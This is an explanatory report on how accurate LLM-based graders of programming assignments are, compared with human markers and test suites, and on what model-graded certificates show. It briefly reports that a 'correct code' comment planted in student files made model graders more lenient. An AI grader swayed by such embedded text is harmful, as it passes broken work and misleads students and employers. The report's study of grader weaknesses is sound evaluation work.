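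Real over-marking varies from script to script. A student with 60 marks has no room for 10 more, so weaker scripts may well gain more than the average, which would raise the number of false passes further. Passing a whole exam also doesn't show that any particular program works. Even so, the calculation suggests that a friendly-sounding edit to a prompt could decide whether a large part of a class passes.

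To use the strict instruction to correct a generous model, an instructor would have to know in advance that the model is generous on that exam. With the same wording, Qwen2.5-72B's error halved on the machine learning exam but tripled on the vision exam. Individual marks can also be wrong when the average is nearly right. With the strict instruction, Gemma 3 12B's marks on the machine learning exam were only 0.1 too high on average, but its typical error was 6.8 marks, more than the level of disagreement between human markers.

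Leaving out the model answer also made the grading more lenient. Without it, Flash-Lite went from 1.8 marks too low to 3.3 too high on the vision exam, and from 6.0 to 12.2 marks too high on the machine learning exam. A course without model answers may therefore get more false passes.

Models can be generous with essays too. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* compares ChatGPT with human markers on 50 undergraduate bioscience essays. ChatGPT generally gave higher marks, and its marks varied less from essay to essay. Times Higher Education described the comparison in an August 2026 article, *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*.

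### Training a model on human marks

A more lasting fix is to train the model on work that people have already marked. Habibullah and colleagues did this with five small open models, training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The training data was about 3,900 answers, each paired with the average of its two human marks. They held out a fifth of the students from each exam for testing.

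The table gives the average error for those students. The figures for the models are averages across all five.

| Marker | Computer vision (out of 35) | Machine learning (out of about 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans, against each other | 2.83 | 5.19 |
| Models before training | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| Models trained only on the other exam | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| Models trained on both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |

After training on both exams, the models' scores were on average less than one mark too high. In the third-marker test, they did better than a human in nine of the ten combinations of model and exam, and about as well in the tenth. Before training, the worst model was more than 10 marks off for 43 of the 114 held-out students on the vision exam, and afterwards no model was that far off for more than one of them.

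The strict instruction also had little effect on the trained models, raising their errors by at most 0.32 marks. The lenient instruction affected them more. On the machine learning exam, it raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's error from 3.45 to 5.26, slightly above the level of disagreement among human markers.

These results are impressive for models small enough to run on a university's own computers, but the test conditions were favourable. The students in the test set had answered the same questions as those in the training set, so the models had already seen hundreds of marked answers to each question. The third row of the table is a closer guide to how the models would do on next year's exam, which will have new questions. In that row, the average error stayed above the human disagreement level on both exams. Both exams also came from the same university.

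Collecting the marks also takes a lot of work, because two people had to mark everything in the training set. A model trained to reproduce human marks will also tend to repeat the markers' consistent mistakes. If they regularly gave full marks to programs with a certain bug, the model learned to do the same.

### A pilot with almost no agreement

Qiu and colleagues compared their grading system's scores with tutors' marks for 79 submissions at UNSW Canberra and found a correlation of −0.177. With so few submissions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.38 to +0.05, but even +0.05 would mean almost no agreement.

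The system was also much harsher than the tutors. Its scores averaged 60 out of 100, while the tutors' marks averaged 81 for a larger group of 184 submissions. Instructors using these scores would have had more reason to worry about failing good work than about passing broken code.

The model and the tutors did not give high marks to the same students. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the two had different philosophies of marking but recognised similar levels of quality, because both sets of marks had a similar shape, with most students towards the top and a tail of low marks. But a similar shape does not show that they agreed, because shuffling the model's scores randomly among the students would leave the shape unchanged.

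Technical failures may explain part of this. The researchers ran the system on 120 submissions, but it flagged 41 for manual review and gave each a provisional score of zero. The comparison excluded these, but some of the remaining 79 may also have had problems. In one published example, a tutor praised a student's documentation and said the work covered every part of the rubric, while the system reported that the code and text were missing. If the model never received the file, its score isn't evidence of how well it judges code.

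In another example, a tutor noticed from the output that a student's program predicted oil extraction with no gas injected, and advised the student to always check the output. The system's comment, beside the tutor's, was that the function for calculating gradients met all the criteria. The two comments may concern different parts of the assignment, and both may be right. But a grader that checks a program piece by piece can approve every piece it looks at without noticing that the final answer makes no sense.

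### Short commands and consistent instructors

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) covers much shorter answers. Second-year students at the University of Vigo in Spain sat an exam on bash, the language for typing commands into a Linux computer. Three experienced instructors independently marked 1,200 answers, each worth between 0.25 and 1.25 marks. They used a rubric they had refined over several terms, which listed accepted solutions, common mistakes and the deduction for each.

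The instructors differed by only 0.028 marks per answer, and the correlation between their marks was 0.949. No model came close to this level of agreement. The table shows the results when the models had the same rubric. The instructors' counts and fail rate are averages.

| Marker | Average error per answer | Answers given zero | Answers given full marks | Students failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
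| Three instructors | 0.028 (against each other) | 350 | 557 | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.100 | 327 | 452 | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.124 | 232 | 367 | 47.1% |
| GLM-5 | 0.126 | 312 | 402 | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.132 | 213 | 381 | 37.9% |

GPT-5.2 gave an average exam grade of 5.40 out of 10, almost identical to the instructors' 5.41, but it had the largest error per answer. It gave far fewer zeros than the instructors, so it must have given some credit to more than a hundred answers that they marked zero. It also gave full marks much less often. The extra credit for bad answers and the missing credit for good ones nearly cancelled out in the average.

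The fail rates are also less informative than they look. The percentages are consistent with a class of 87 students, which would mean GPT-5.2 failed about four fewer students than the instructors did on average, while two of the instructors differed from each other by five.

Without the rubric, every model marked lower and less accurately, and the errors rose to between 0.144 and 0.184. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude that a good rubric matters more than the choice of model, but the two effects are fairly close. The rubric cut errors by 0.041 to 0.052 marks, and the best and worst models differed by 0.040 without it.

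They also conclude that models agree less with humans as questions become more complex, and recommend human review for the harder ones. Their results only weakly support that conclusion. Gemini's agreement barely changed across the four levels of difficulty, and Claude and GLM agreed with the instructors more on the hardest questions than on the second-easiest. Only GPT-5.2 had its lowest agreement on the hardest questions.

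A more convincing finding is that the models, which saw each question separately, sometimes marked an answer wrong when it depended on an earlier one. For example, a student might correctly create a folder or file in one question and use it in the next, but the models could reject the second answer because the name differed from the one in the reference solution. The instructors recognised that the answers were consistent. Giving the model the whole exam might help, but the researchers did not test this.

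### Why the results differ so much

Agreement between models and human markers depends partly on the standard of comparison, which varies. The table compares the most accurate model in each exam with the people who marked that exam.

| Exam | Human disagreement | Best model's error | Model error / human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAUST computer vision | 2.61 | 1.64 | 0.6 |
| KAUST machine learning | 5.13 | 3.40 | 0.7 |
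| Vigo Linux commands | 0.028 | 0.100 | 3.6 |

These results do not show that models grade neural-network programs better than one-line commands, because the human marking also differed. At KAUST, 20 people marked one exam and 49 marked the other, and they had to judge long, open-ended notebooks. At Vigo, three experienced instructors marked short answers using a list of deductions. Gemini looks worse at Vigo largely because the instructors there were so consistent. The UNSW Canberra researchers did not report how closely two tutors would have agreed, so there is no human baseline for comparison. They do say that tutors applied the rubric unevenly, which would lower any grader's correlation with the tutors' marks.

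Correlation with human markers also depends on the spread of marks. At Vigo, instructors gave about three-quarters of the answers either zero or full marks, so a model that can tell a right command from a wrong one will get a high correlation even if it handles partial credit badly. At UNSW Canberra, most students did well and the lowest tutor mark was 42, so the model had to separate good work from very good work. Small differences between the model's marks and the tutors' can then reorder much of the class.

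The models also worked with different information. At KAUST, they had a model answer, a detailed rubric and the student's full code for one question. The UNSW system split one assignment into 24 separately graded parts, and for some parts the model received only an extract, such as the student's explanation of the results. Splitting the assignment makes each decision simpler, but it creates more places where a file can go missing and can keep the model from detecting contradictions between parts.

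No study varied all of these factors on the same scripts, so it is impossible to say how much each one contributed. The KAUST results show that these factors can matter as much as the choice of model. On the machine learning exam, Flash-Lite gave the same student code about 12 more marks on average with the lenient prompt than with the neutral one.

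## Does running the code solve the problem?

Running a program shows for certain what it does on the inputs tried. A comment such as "correct code" doesn't change the result, and neither do scrambled variable names. For most coursework, a decent test suite therefore measures correctness better than a model grader that only reads the code. But in two university courses, the instructors' tests passed about 15% of the programs that researchers later identified as faulty, and other suites have failed hundreds of working programs. Adding a model grader to the tests can help, though how much depends on whether both miss the same programs.

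### Faults that instructors' tests miss

*Automating Autograding* covers 26 C exercises from an introductory course at the University of Auckland. The researchers ran the 26,787 student submissions that compiled on two test suites, the instructor's and one that GPT-4 had written from the task and a reference solution. The suites agreed on 87% of the submissions, and the researchers inspected the other 3,568 by hand. They left out 1,051 of these, either because the task was ambiguous or because the program had a fault such as reading past the end of an array, which in C can give the right output on one run and the wrong one on the next. The remaining submissions gave these results:

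| Test suite | Broken programs passed | Working programs failed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor's | 1,260 of 8,595 (14.7%) | 0 of 17,141 |
| GPT-4's | 23 of 8,595 (0.3%) | 1,234 of 17,141 (7.2%) |

All four error counts could be too low. The researchers accepted any verdict on which the two suites agreed, so a fault that both suites missed does not appear in the table.

The 15% is also an average over very different exercises. In 11 of the 26, the instructor's tests missed nothing that GPT-4's tests caught. But 789 of the 1,260 missed faults came from one exercise, which asked for a recursive function that reverses a number's digits. The faulty programs failed on inputs such as 0 and 1000, which the instructor's tests did not cover.

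Tests can miss faulty programs even after years of refinement. *Automatic and Scalable Detection of Logical Errors in Functional Programming Assignments* (Song, Lee and Oh, 2019) examined 4,060 submissions to a course at Korea University, where staff had improved their tests over three years. Those tests caught 538 faulty programs. The paper's tool, which searches for an input on which a student's program and the reference solution behave differently, caught 631. The tests therefore missed at least 93 faulty programs, or 15% of those the tool found. One of these programs was supposed to differentiate formulas but gave 0 as the derivative of 1 × *x*. It had received full marks, and the tool exposed the fault in 0.2 seconds.

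Random inputs are a simpler way to find such faults. Sridhara, Hou and colleagues (2016), in *Fuzz Testing Projects in Massive Courses*, added 100 randomly generated games to the tests for a dice-game project in a 1,400-student course at UC Berkeley. More than 48% of the students at some point had a draft that passed all the hand-written tests but failed the random ones. Random testing can still need many inputs, as 6% of the errors appeared only after more than 500 games.

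A proof can cover every possible input, but it is hard to get. *Formal Autograding in a Classroom (Experience Report)* describes a course that used Stainless, software that tries to prove that a student's function always gives the same result as a reference solution. With one reference solution for each of four short exercises, Stainless proved 60 submissions correct and found 219 incorrect, but it ran out of time on 134. Some of these used a standard method for finding the greatest common divisor that differed from the reference. Students whose programs Stainless could not prove correct got zero, although these marks did not count towards the course. Requiring a proof for a certificate would therefore rarely certify broken code, but it would deny certificates to many capable students.

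### Planting faults to check the tests

Before any student submits work, an instructor can check a test suite with *mutation testing*, which makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. The suite's mutation score is the share of altered programs that its tests catch.

*Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (Challen and Nordick, 2025) describes Questioner, a grading system with this check built in, made for a large introductory course at the University of Illinois. The instructor writes a task and a solution. Questioner plants faults in the solution, then compares each altered version with the original on random inputs until it has caught them all. For one exercise, which asks whether three numbers are in increasing order, Questioner made nine altered versions and needed 21 inputs to catch them. If any go uncaught, the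 instructor has to add inputs or confirm that the change was harmless.

Tests with a perfect mutation score can still miss students' mistakes, as the quiz-mark function shows. A correct solution could add up the marks, subtract the lowest and divide by the number of marks minus one. Suppose the planted faults replace the subtraction with an addition, the lowest mark with the highest, or "minus one" with "plus one". A single test on the marks 4, 7 and 10 catches all three, which gives the suite a perfect score. The suite still passes the student's function because it has no list with tied lowest marks. No small change to this solution would produce the student's mistake.

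More random lists would probably catch it. With 21 random lists of five whole-number marks from 0 to 10, the chance that none has a tie for lowest is less than 1%. But a system that stops once it has caught every planted fault might stop after the first list. Questioner lets instructors add their own examples of wrong programs, and faulty submissions from previous years would be a good source.

Some evidence suggests that mutation scores are useful in practice. *On the use of mutation analysis for evaluating student test suite quality* reports that, across 2,711 student assignments, a suite's mutation score correlated strongly with its ability to catch faults planted by hand. The correlation with catching real faulty student programs was weaker but still moderately strong. Students wrote these suites, so the results may not carry over exactly to instructors' tests.

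Challen and Nordick report that they never had to drop a quiz question because of inaccurate grading. This is reassuring about false rejection but is only weak evidence against false acceptance, which students are less likely to complain about.

### Answers written to fit the tests

A student who knows the test inputs can write a program that looks up the expected outputs. At Berkeley, every student received the same random games, so the staff gave out only a hash of the correct results. Students could check whether their own results produced the same hash, but they could not see which game had gone wrong, and this made debugging slow. In a survey with 1,245 responses, 46% of students said they spent at least an hour on errors that the random games revealed, and 19% said they spent more than four hours.

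Challen and Nordick have seen frustrated students try to list the test cases in a long chain of `if` statements. Questioner rejects any program with far more branches than the reference solution. If the task is to add one to a number, Questioner could still pass a function that works for every number except 960950, but a student who can write that function has presumably learned to solve the problem.

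Programs can also come to fit the tests without any intent to cheat. Song and colleagues gave an automatic repair tool ten of a course's grading tests and a student's formula evaluator that added where it should have subtracted. The tool left the faulty subtraction alone and changed the addition, so that *x* + *y* became *y* + *y*. The program then passed all ten tests, even though both operations were wrong. A student who keeps editing until the tests pass could end up with a similar program.

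### Tests that fail working programs

GPT-4's tests rejected 1,234 working programs at Auckland, 1,224 of them because of four bad tests in two exercises. One exercise asked students to replace the letters between two positions in a string and stated that the first position would never come after the second, but GPT-4 wrote a test in which it did. Some programs handled this invalid case the same way as the reference solution and passed, while others equally correct failed.

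People write such tests too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used benchmark with 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had often failed. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks they reviewed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task did not mention, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had asked for.

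In one task with narrow tests, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. A solution that gives the function another name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In a task with wide tests, the description covers one of three bugs that the original developers fixed together, and the tests check all three.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely to be flawed. If every other task were sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so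 an incomplete solution could pass.

These tests are probably worse for grading than a typical instructor's. Developers wrote them to check one change, and the benchmark's creators reused them to judge other people's solutions. A course that takes its final projects from real software could easily have the same problem. For ordinary exercises, the simplest safeguard is to state every name and format the tests rely on.

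### Method, partial credit and open-ended work

Tests compare outputs, so they can pass a program that uses the wrong method. In the course that used Stainless, one student found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by trying every candidate from the smaller number down. The program gives the same answers as the standard method but takes much longer on large numbers. Software can measure some of these differences. Questioner counts the lines a program executes and the branches it contains, and requires recursion if the reference solution is recursive. A human or a model still has to read the code to judge whether the names are clear and the design is sensible.

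Partial credit depends heavily on how the instructor divides up the tests. *Diagnosability, Adequacy & Size* (Clegg, McMinn and Fraser, 2022) gives the example of a function that should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first. If the only test uses 3 and 2, the function gets 100%. With a second test that uses 2 and 3, it gets 50%. If two tests each try both orders, it gets 0%.

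Researchers graded real students' programs for five Java tasks with many different test suites. The marks for the same program had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, enough to move many students across a pass mark. Suites that caught more planted faults tended to give marks closer to the program's median mark. Those suites were therefore more consistent, but the median mark is not necessarily fair.

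Comparing outputs with a reference solution also requires a task with exactly one right output for each input, as Sridhara and colleagues note. Instructors can relax this requirement in simple cases, for example by checking that a shuffled list contains the same items as the original. For open-ended work, running the code shows only whether it finishes and what it prints, so someone still has to judge the student's choices.

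### A model grader compared with the tests for 70 exercises

In *One Workflow to Grade Them All*, Chandarana and Ramachandra (2026) used existing tests to create a rubric for a model grader. Both work at Codio, whose platform hosted the online Python course they studied. They presented the work to the American Society for Engineering Education.

They first had Claude Sonnet 3.7 turn each automatic check into a written criterion. In 67 of the 68 exercises whose tests they could export, every check had a matching criterion. The model then graded 14,000 past submissions, 200 for each of 70 exercises, with roughly equal numbers of passes and fails. For each submission, the model received the task, a sample solution, the student's code and the criteria, and it judged each criterion separately without running any code.

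| | Tests passed the criterion | Tests failed the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Model passed it** | 28,006 | 1,378 |
| **Model failed it** | 247 | 11,325 |

The model agreed with the tests on 96% of the criteria, while a grader that passed everything would have agreed on 69%. The model passed 10.8% of the criteria that the tests had failed, but failed only 0.9% of those that the tests had passed.

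Chandarana and Ramachandra suggest that the extra passes may have come from overly strict tests, a requirement missing from the written criterion, or a fault the model missed. They did not sort the disagreements by cause, so 10.8% can't be treated as the model's false acceptance rate. The figure also applies to single criteria, not whole programs. A broken program passes overall only if the model misjudges every check it fails, whether that is one check or several.

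The false rejection rate is far lower than in most experiments where a model had only a task description, probably because the criteria told the model exactly what the tests check, which left it less room to invent requirements. But a rubric copied from the tests will usually have the same gaps, and the researchers did not measure whether the model could find faults that the tests had missed.

A course that already has these tests should therefore use them to decide whether a program passes, and use the model to write the explanation. Chandarana and Ramachandra plan a similar approach in which the model receives the test results before it writes feedback.

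### Running the model's proposed repair

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* proposes a filter for model graders that reject too much working code. When the model rejects a program, it also has to write a repaired version. The filter runs both versions on the existing tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o generates from the task, then decides as follows:

| Original program | Repaired program | Final verdict |
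|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and behaves the same | Pass, because the repair was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Pass, because the repair broke a working program |
| Fails | Passes | Fail, because the repair fixed a real fault |
| Fails | Fails | Return to the existing tests and let the model try again, up to twice; if this settles nothing, the rejection stands |

The next table shows the results on MBPP, the largest of the three collections, in percent.

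| Model | Broken code passed, before → after | Working code failed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 → 0.4 | 88.7 → 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3 → 5.6 | 61.2 → 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.1 → 10.2 | 30.1 → 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 4.3 → 4.7 | 74.1 → 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 → 1.7 | 90.8 → 23.6 |

Across the five models, the average false rejection rate fell from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 55% to 16% on HumanEval. The filter acts only on rejections, so it can't stop a model from passing broken code. Gemini's small improvement in the first column is probably chance variation between runs. On QuixBugs, false acceptance rose by 2.5 percentage points (one program in 40) for most models. Jin and Chen attribute the increase to the collection's shallow tests, which some broken programs pass.

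These are large gains over the model alone, but the tests alone might have done better. The working programs were the collections' own reference solutions, which should pass the collections' tests, so running only those tests would have rejected almost none of them, whereas the filter rejected 29%. Jin and Chen do not report this comparison. Some of the remaining false rejections may come from generated tests that require more than the task does, as four of GPT-4's tests did at Auckland.

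The repair could still be useful where a course has few tests. If the original and repaired programs give different outputs for some input, an instructor can decide which output is right for that input. This takes much less time than reading an explanation of why the logic might be wrong.

### Combining tests with a model grader

In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 programs are broken, and a model grader passes 40% of the broken ones and fails 25% of the working ones. If the course also has tests that pass 10% of the broken programs and all of the working ones, the number of broken programs that pass overall depends on how the course combines the two results and on whether the tests and the model wrongly pass the same programs.

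| A program passes if | Broken programs passed, errors independent | Broken programs passed, errors coincide | Working programs not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes it | 120 | 120 | 175 |
| The tests pass it | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Both pass it | 12 | 30 | 175 |
| Either passes it | 138 | 120 | 0 |

If the errors are independent, the model passes 12 (40%) of the 30 broken programs that the tests miss. If the errors coincide, it passes all 30, so adding it doesn't catch any more broken programs. In both cases, the model fails 175 working programs, and course staff have to review these to avoid failing them automatically.

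Jin and Chen's filter works much like the last row, because a program can pass by satisfying either the model or the tests. This rule suits strict graders like the ones they tested. With a grader that passes 40% of broken code, the filter would let through more broken programs than the tests alone.

Tests and a grading model probably miss the same faults more often than chance would predict, but not always. Faults that escape the tests tend to involve unusual inputs, and a model that tries only ordinary inputs will miss them too. The overlap is likely to be larger if the same model writes the tests and grades the code.

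The best recent models accept fewer of the broken programs that pass the tests than this might suggest. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of the broken contest programs that had passed the standard tests. At that rate, 3 of the 30 broken programs would pass both checks. GPT-5.5 also failed 3% to 20% of working contest programs, depending on difficulty, so a course would have to review 21 to 140 working programs. Contest tasks have unusually precise descriptions, so a model would probably do worse on a loosely specified project.

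### Which disagreements to review first

With independent errors, the 1,000 programs divide like this:

| Tests | Model grader | Broken | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 12 | 525 |
| Pass | Fail | 18 | 175 |
| Fail | Pass | 108 | 0 |
| Fail | Fail | 162 | 0 |

Before reading individual programs, the instructor should look for exercises with unusually many disagreements. At Auckland, four of the 26 exercises produced 80% of the disagreements between the two test suites. The causes were a few bad tests, some missing inputs and a task that did not define what to do when a search found nothing. Correcting those exercises and rerunning the tests would have settled thousands of cases without an instructor reading them one by one. Disagreements between tests and a model grader may be less concentrated, but Chandarana and Ramachandra also found some that pointed to flaws in the tests.

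To avoid certifying broken programs, the next programs to review are those that pass the tests but that the model marks as failing. Without a review, they would get a passing grade because they passed the tests. In the example, 18 of these 193 programs are broken, so a reviewer would read about 11 programs for each broken one found. If the model missed the same broken programs as the tests, the reviewer would read 175 programs and find none that were broken.

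Asking the model for a failing input makes this group easier to handle. Software can run the student's program and the reference solution on that input and compare the outputs. If they differ, the program should go to the top of the list, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the task allows the input and that the reference output is correct. If they match, or if the model can't supply an input, the complaint is much weaker and the program can wait.

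Programs that fail the tests but pass the model matter more for fairness to students. In the example, all 108 are broken, because the tests never fail working code. If the tests failed 2% of the working programs, or 14 programs, the model would pass 10 or 11 of them, and about one in 11 of the programs that the tests fail and the model passes would deserve to pass. Someone should check these programs before a failing grade becomes final, starting with those that fail only one test, since a single bad test could have caused the failure.

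## What does a certificate show if a model graded the work?

A certificate based on a model's grading shows that someone submitted work the model accepted, perhaps after several attempts. How well this indicates the person's ability depends on the grader's error rates, the limit on attempts and whether the grading software ran the code. Employers can't always find these details. For example, Coursera's *AI Grading in Peer Reviews*, which describes the online learning platform's own model grader, gives the pass rate but not the share of inadequate work that passed.

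### Who or what does the grading

Coursera first used this grader for written assignments that other learners would otherwise mark. The model applies the instructor's rubric and graded about 300,000 submissions in a beta test. It handled only text, and Coursera excluded courses that count towards a degree.

AI grading of code came later, in September 2025, when Coursera's chief product officer, Supanc, announced AI-graded questions for "essays, code, and video" in *New AI-powered innovations on Coursera* (2025). The questions were at first for selected partners and business customers. AI also generates the rubrics. Supanc does not say whether the software runs the code, whether a person checks the verdicts or how often they are wrong. In Coursera's tools for universities, by contrast, the model suggests a score and feedback, and Coursera says a human grader makes the final decision.

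Udacity, which sells project-based courses in programming and other technical subjects, has people make the final judgment. According to Udacity's *Real-Time AI. Real-World Mentors*, an AI assistant helps learners while they work, and industry experts review the finished projects. Udacity tells learners that the reviewer checks each project against a rubric and returns "Meets Specifications" or "Requires Changes". *Expert Evaluation of 300 Projects per Day* reports that Udacity's hired reviewers evaluated 61,000 projects in 12 months, soon after the company moved to project-based courses in 2014. Human review doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. The volunteers in Messer's experiment agreed only slightly better than chance on whether short Java programs were correct.

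OpenAI offers two kinds of credential. Its free Academy courses, three of which teach its coding agent Codex, end in a test of 10 to 20 questions with a pass mark of 80%. OpenAI states that the resulting badges and certificates of completion "are not certifications". It hopes to certify 10 million Americans by 2030 through a separate programme. OpenAI (2025) made a stronger claim for this programme when it launched the first course, saying the certification would verify "job-ready AI skills". Some of the programme's assessments are role plays that can return a score and an AI-generated summary of feedback. OpenAI does not explain on its help page what determines the score or whether a person reviews it. These assessments test how well people use AI, so the error rates of code graders do not apply to them.

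Sites that host coding tests for job applicants, such as HackerRank and CodeSignal, are best known for running the candidate's code on test cases, as is LeetCode, where many applicants practise. Evidence about test suites is therefore a better guide to those results than evidence about model grading. An employer who also receives a "code quality" score should ask whether a model produced it.

### What Coursera's pass rates leave open

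In the beta test, 72% of first attempts passed when the model graded them, compared with 88% when other learners did. The model's grades were also 3% lower on average, and it gave fewer perfect scores. Coursera describes these results as signs of increased rigour.

Peer grading sets a low standard. Learners often have to grade other people's work before they can see their own score, and some do it without looking at the work. Class Central's *The Problems of Peer Assessments at Scale* warns that even a blank submission might pass. A model that reads every submission and applies the same rubric to each could make a certificate more trustworthy than peer grading does.

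Model grading also makes the certificate easier to get for people who deserve it. Learners received a grade within a minute, on average, instead of after 15 hours, and course completions within a day of reaching the assignment rose by 16.7%. Many people who want a certificate could not pay for an expert to read each project, but GPT-5.5, one of the more expensive graders, judged contest programs for about $0.29 each.

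Even so, the lower pass rate doesn't prove that grading improved, because the rate would also fall if the model rejected more good work. Coursera's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

Coursera checked some grades by hand, but mostly where learners were unhappy. About 7% of learners switched from the model to peer grading, and 84% of these had not received a passing grade from the model. These switches prompted manual reviews, but Coursera's account does not include the results. Only about 1% of learners switched after passing, so reviews of this kind can find false rejections but will miss most false acceptances.

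### From a passing score to a job

Testing specialists use the term *validity argument* for the reasoning that leads from a test score to a conclusion about a person. For a programming certificate, it goes roughly like this:

1. The submitted program passed, so it does what the task requires.
2. The person wrote a program that works, so they can write others like it.
3. They can write such programs, so they will do well in a job that involves programming.

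A false acceptance means the program doesn't work, so the first step fails. The other two steps depend on the first, so they are unsupported too, however well the course designer chose the tasks.

The strength of the first step depends on how much more often working code passes than broken code. Statisticians call this the *likelihood ratio*, and it comes from dividing the first pass rate by the second. Some of the graders in earlier experiments compare like this:

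| Grader and type of work | Working code passed | Broken code passed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, easier contest problems | 97% | 7% | 14 |
| GPT-4o, Python contest submissions | 85% | 37% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, changes to open-source projects | 92% | 77% | 1.2 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that a pass is no evidence. If an employer thinks a program is as likely to work as not, a pass from GPT-5.5 on an easy contest problem raises the odds that it works to 14 to 1. A pass from Claude Opus 5.5 on a change to a large project raises them only to 1.2 to 1, or about 54%. This is a problem for certificates because a large final project looks more like real work than a set of short exercises, but a model's verdict on it may be much weaker evidence.

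A certificate holder whose broken program passed may still be able to program. The student who wrote the quiz-mark function that drops every tied lowest mark understands functions, lists and averages. That function would be reasonable evidence for a certificate in basic Python syntax, but poor evidence for one in writing reliable code.

The second step can fail even when the grade is right. The tasks may cover too little, or another person or an AI model may have done the work. Supervised exams help with the latter. Supanc writes that Coursera had proctored more than 15,000 exams since May 2025, and that its measures cut plagiarised submissions by 90%. In the same announcement, Supanc writes that verified skill assessments "show real mastery". Proctoring is good evidence of who took the exam, but the grader can still pass a supervised candidate's broken program.

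The most direct evidence for the third step would compare the job performance of certificate holders with that of similar people without the certificate. OpenAI mentions research in which workers with AI skills earned about 50% more than those without them. That figure is about AI skills in general, so it can't show that people who pass OpenAI's assessments do better work, or that the assessments identify people with those skills. OpenAI has brought in ETS, the testing organisation, and says its partners will help ensure "psychometric rigor", which could eventually produce better evidence.

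### Retakes weaken a pass

Many platforms let people resubmit failed work. This helps them learn and protects those whose working code the grader wrongly rejects, but it also gives broken code more chances to pass.

Suppose a grader passes 10% of broken programs and rejects 25% of working ones, and each attempt is independent. Someone submitting broken code has a 10% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.9^5). For someone submitting working code, those chances are 75% and 99.9%. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a pass is with working code than with broken code, therefore falls from 7.5 for one attempt to 2.4 for five. An employer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the holder passed on the first attempt or the fifth.

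Real attempts are not fully independent. If a grader always gives the same verdict on the same file, resubmitting that file won't change the result. But Tonmoy and colleagues found that model graders often give the same answer different marks. Some faults are also easier to catch than others. Suppose the grader always catches half of the broken programs and passes each of the others 20% of the time. It still passes 10% of broken programs on the first attempt, but 34% within five attempts, compared with 41% if the attempts were independent.

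A learner may also fix the program between attempts, in which case the eventual pass is correct. The risk comes from learners who change only what the grader flagged, or rename a few variables and try again. Udacity blocks further submissions after several that ignore the reviewer's feedback, according to its *Why Can't I Resubmit My Project*. Grading software could do more by saving any input on which the first version failed and running every later version on it.

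Tests without a model grader have the same problem. OpenAI draws each Academy test at random from a bank of 50 questions and lets people who fail try again with a new selection. Someone who knows 35 of the 50 answers is below the 80% standard. If the test has 10 questions, this person has a 36% chance of passing the first time and an 89% chance of passing within five attempts, without learning anything in between. With 20 questions, the chances are 17% and 61%. A longer test lowers these chances, and so would a limit on retakes.

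### Several projects, one blind spot

Requiring several projects has the opposite effect. If a grader passes 20% of broken projects, and its errors are independent, someone who submits five broken projects has a 0.03% chance of passing them all (0.2 to the fifth power). But a grader that rejects 25% of working projects would pass all five of a capable learner's projects only 24% of the time. The platform would have to allow retakes, and these quickly use up the protection:

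| Attempts allowed per project | Chance of passing with five broken projects | Chance of passing with five working projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 72% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 92% |
| 5 | 14% | 99.5% |

In this example, two or three attempts seem a reasonable compromise, especially if a person reviews the work of anyone who uses all of them. Five attempts help capable learners only slightly more than three but make a false certificate about five times as likely.

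The calculation also assumes that the grader's errors on different projects are unrelated, which is probably its weakest assumption. A learner who never thinks about empty lists or tied values will tend to make the same mistake in every project, and a model that doesn't check for such cases will miss it every time. Suppose 20% of the learners who submit broken work make a kind of mistake that the grader always misses, and the grader catches everyone else. It still passes 20% of broken projects, but the same learners pass all five, so the chance of a false certificate is 20% instead of 0.03%. The real chance is probably between these two figures, and a platform could get a better idea of it by checking whether false passes cluster among the same learners.

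Habits can have a similar effect. A learner who starts every file with the comment "correct code", which made graders more lenient in Moon and colleagues' tests, benefits in every project. Five projects graded by the same model are therefore weaker evidence than four such projects and one supervised exam marked by a test suite.

Extra projects also don't help much in detecting a single weak skill. If four of a learner's projects work and the fifth is broken, the learner still earns the certificate if the grader wrongly passes the fifth. That happens 20% of the time on one attempt and 67% of the time within five attempts.

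### Checking 300 passes

A platform can estimate how many of its passes are wrong by checking a random sample. Suppose experts run and read 300 programs that passed, and all of them work. If 1% of all passing programs were broken, the chance of drawing 300 working ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9%. The platform can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of its passing programs are broken. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of programs checked.

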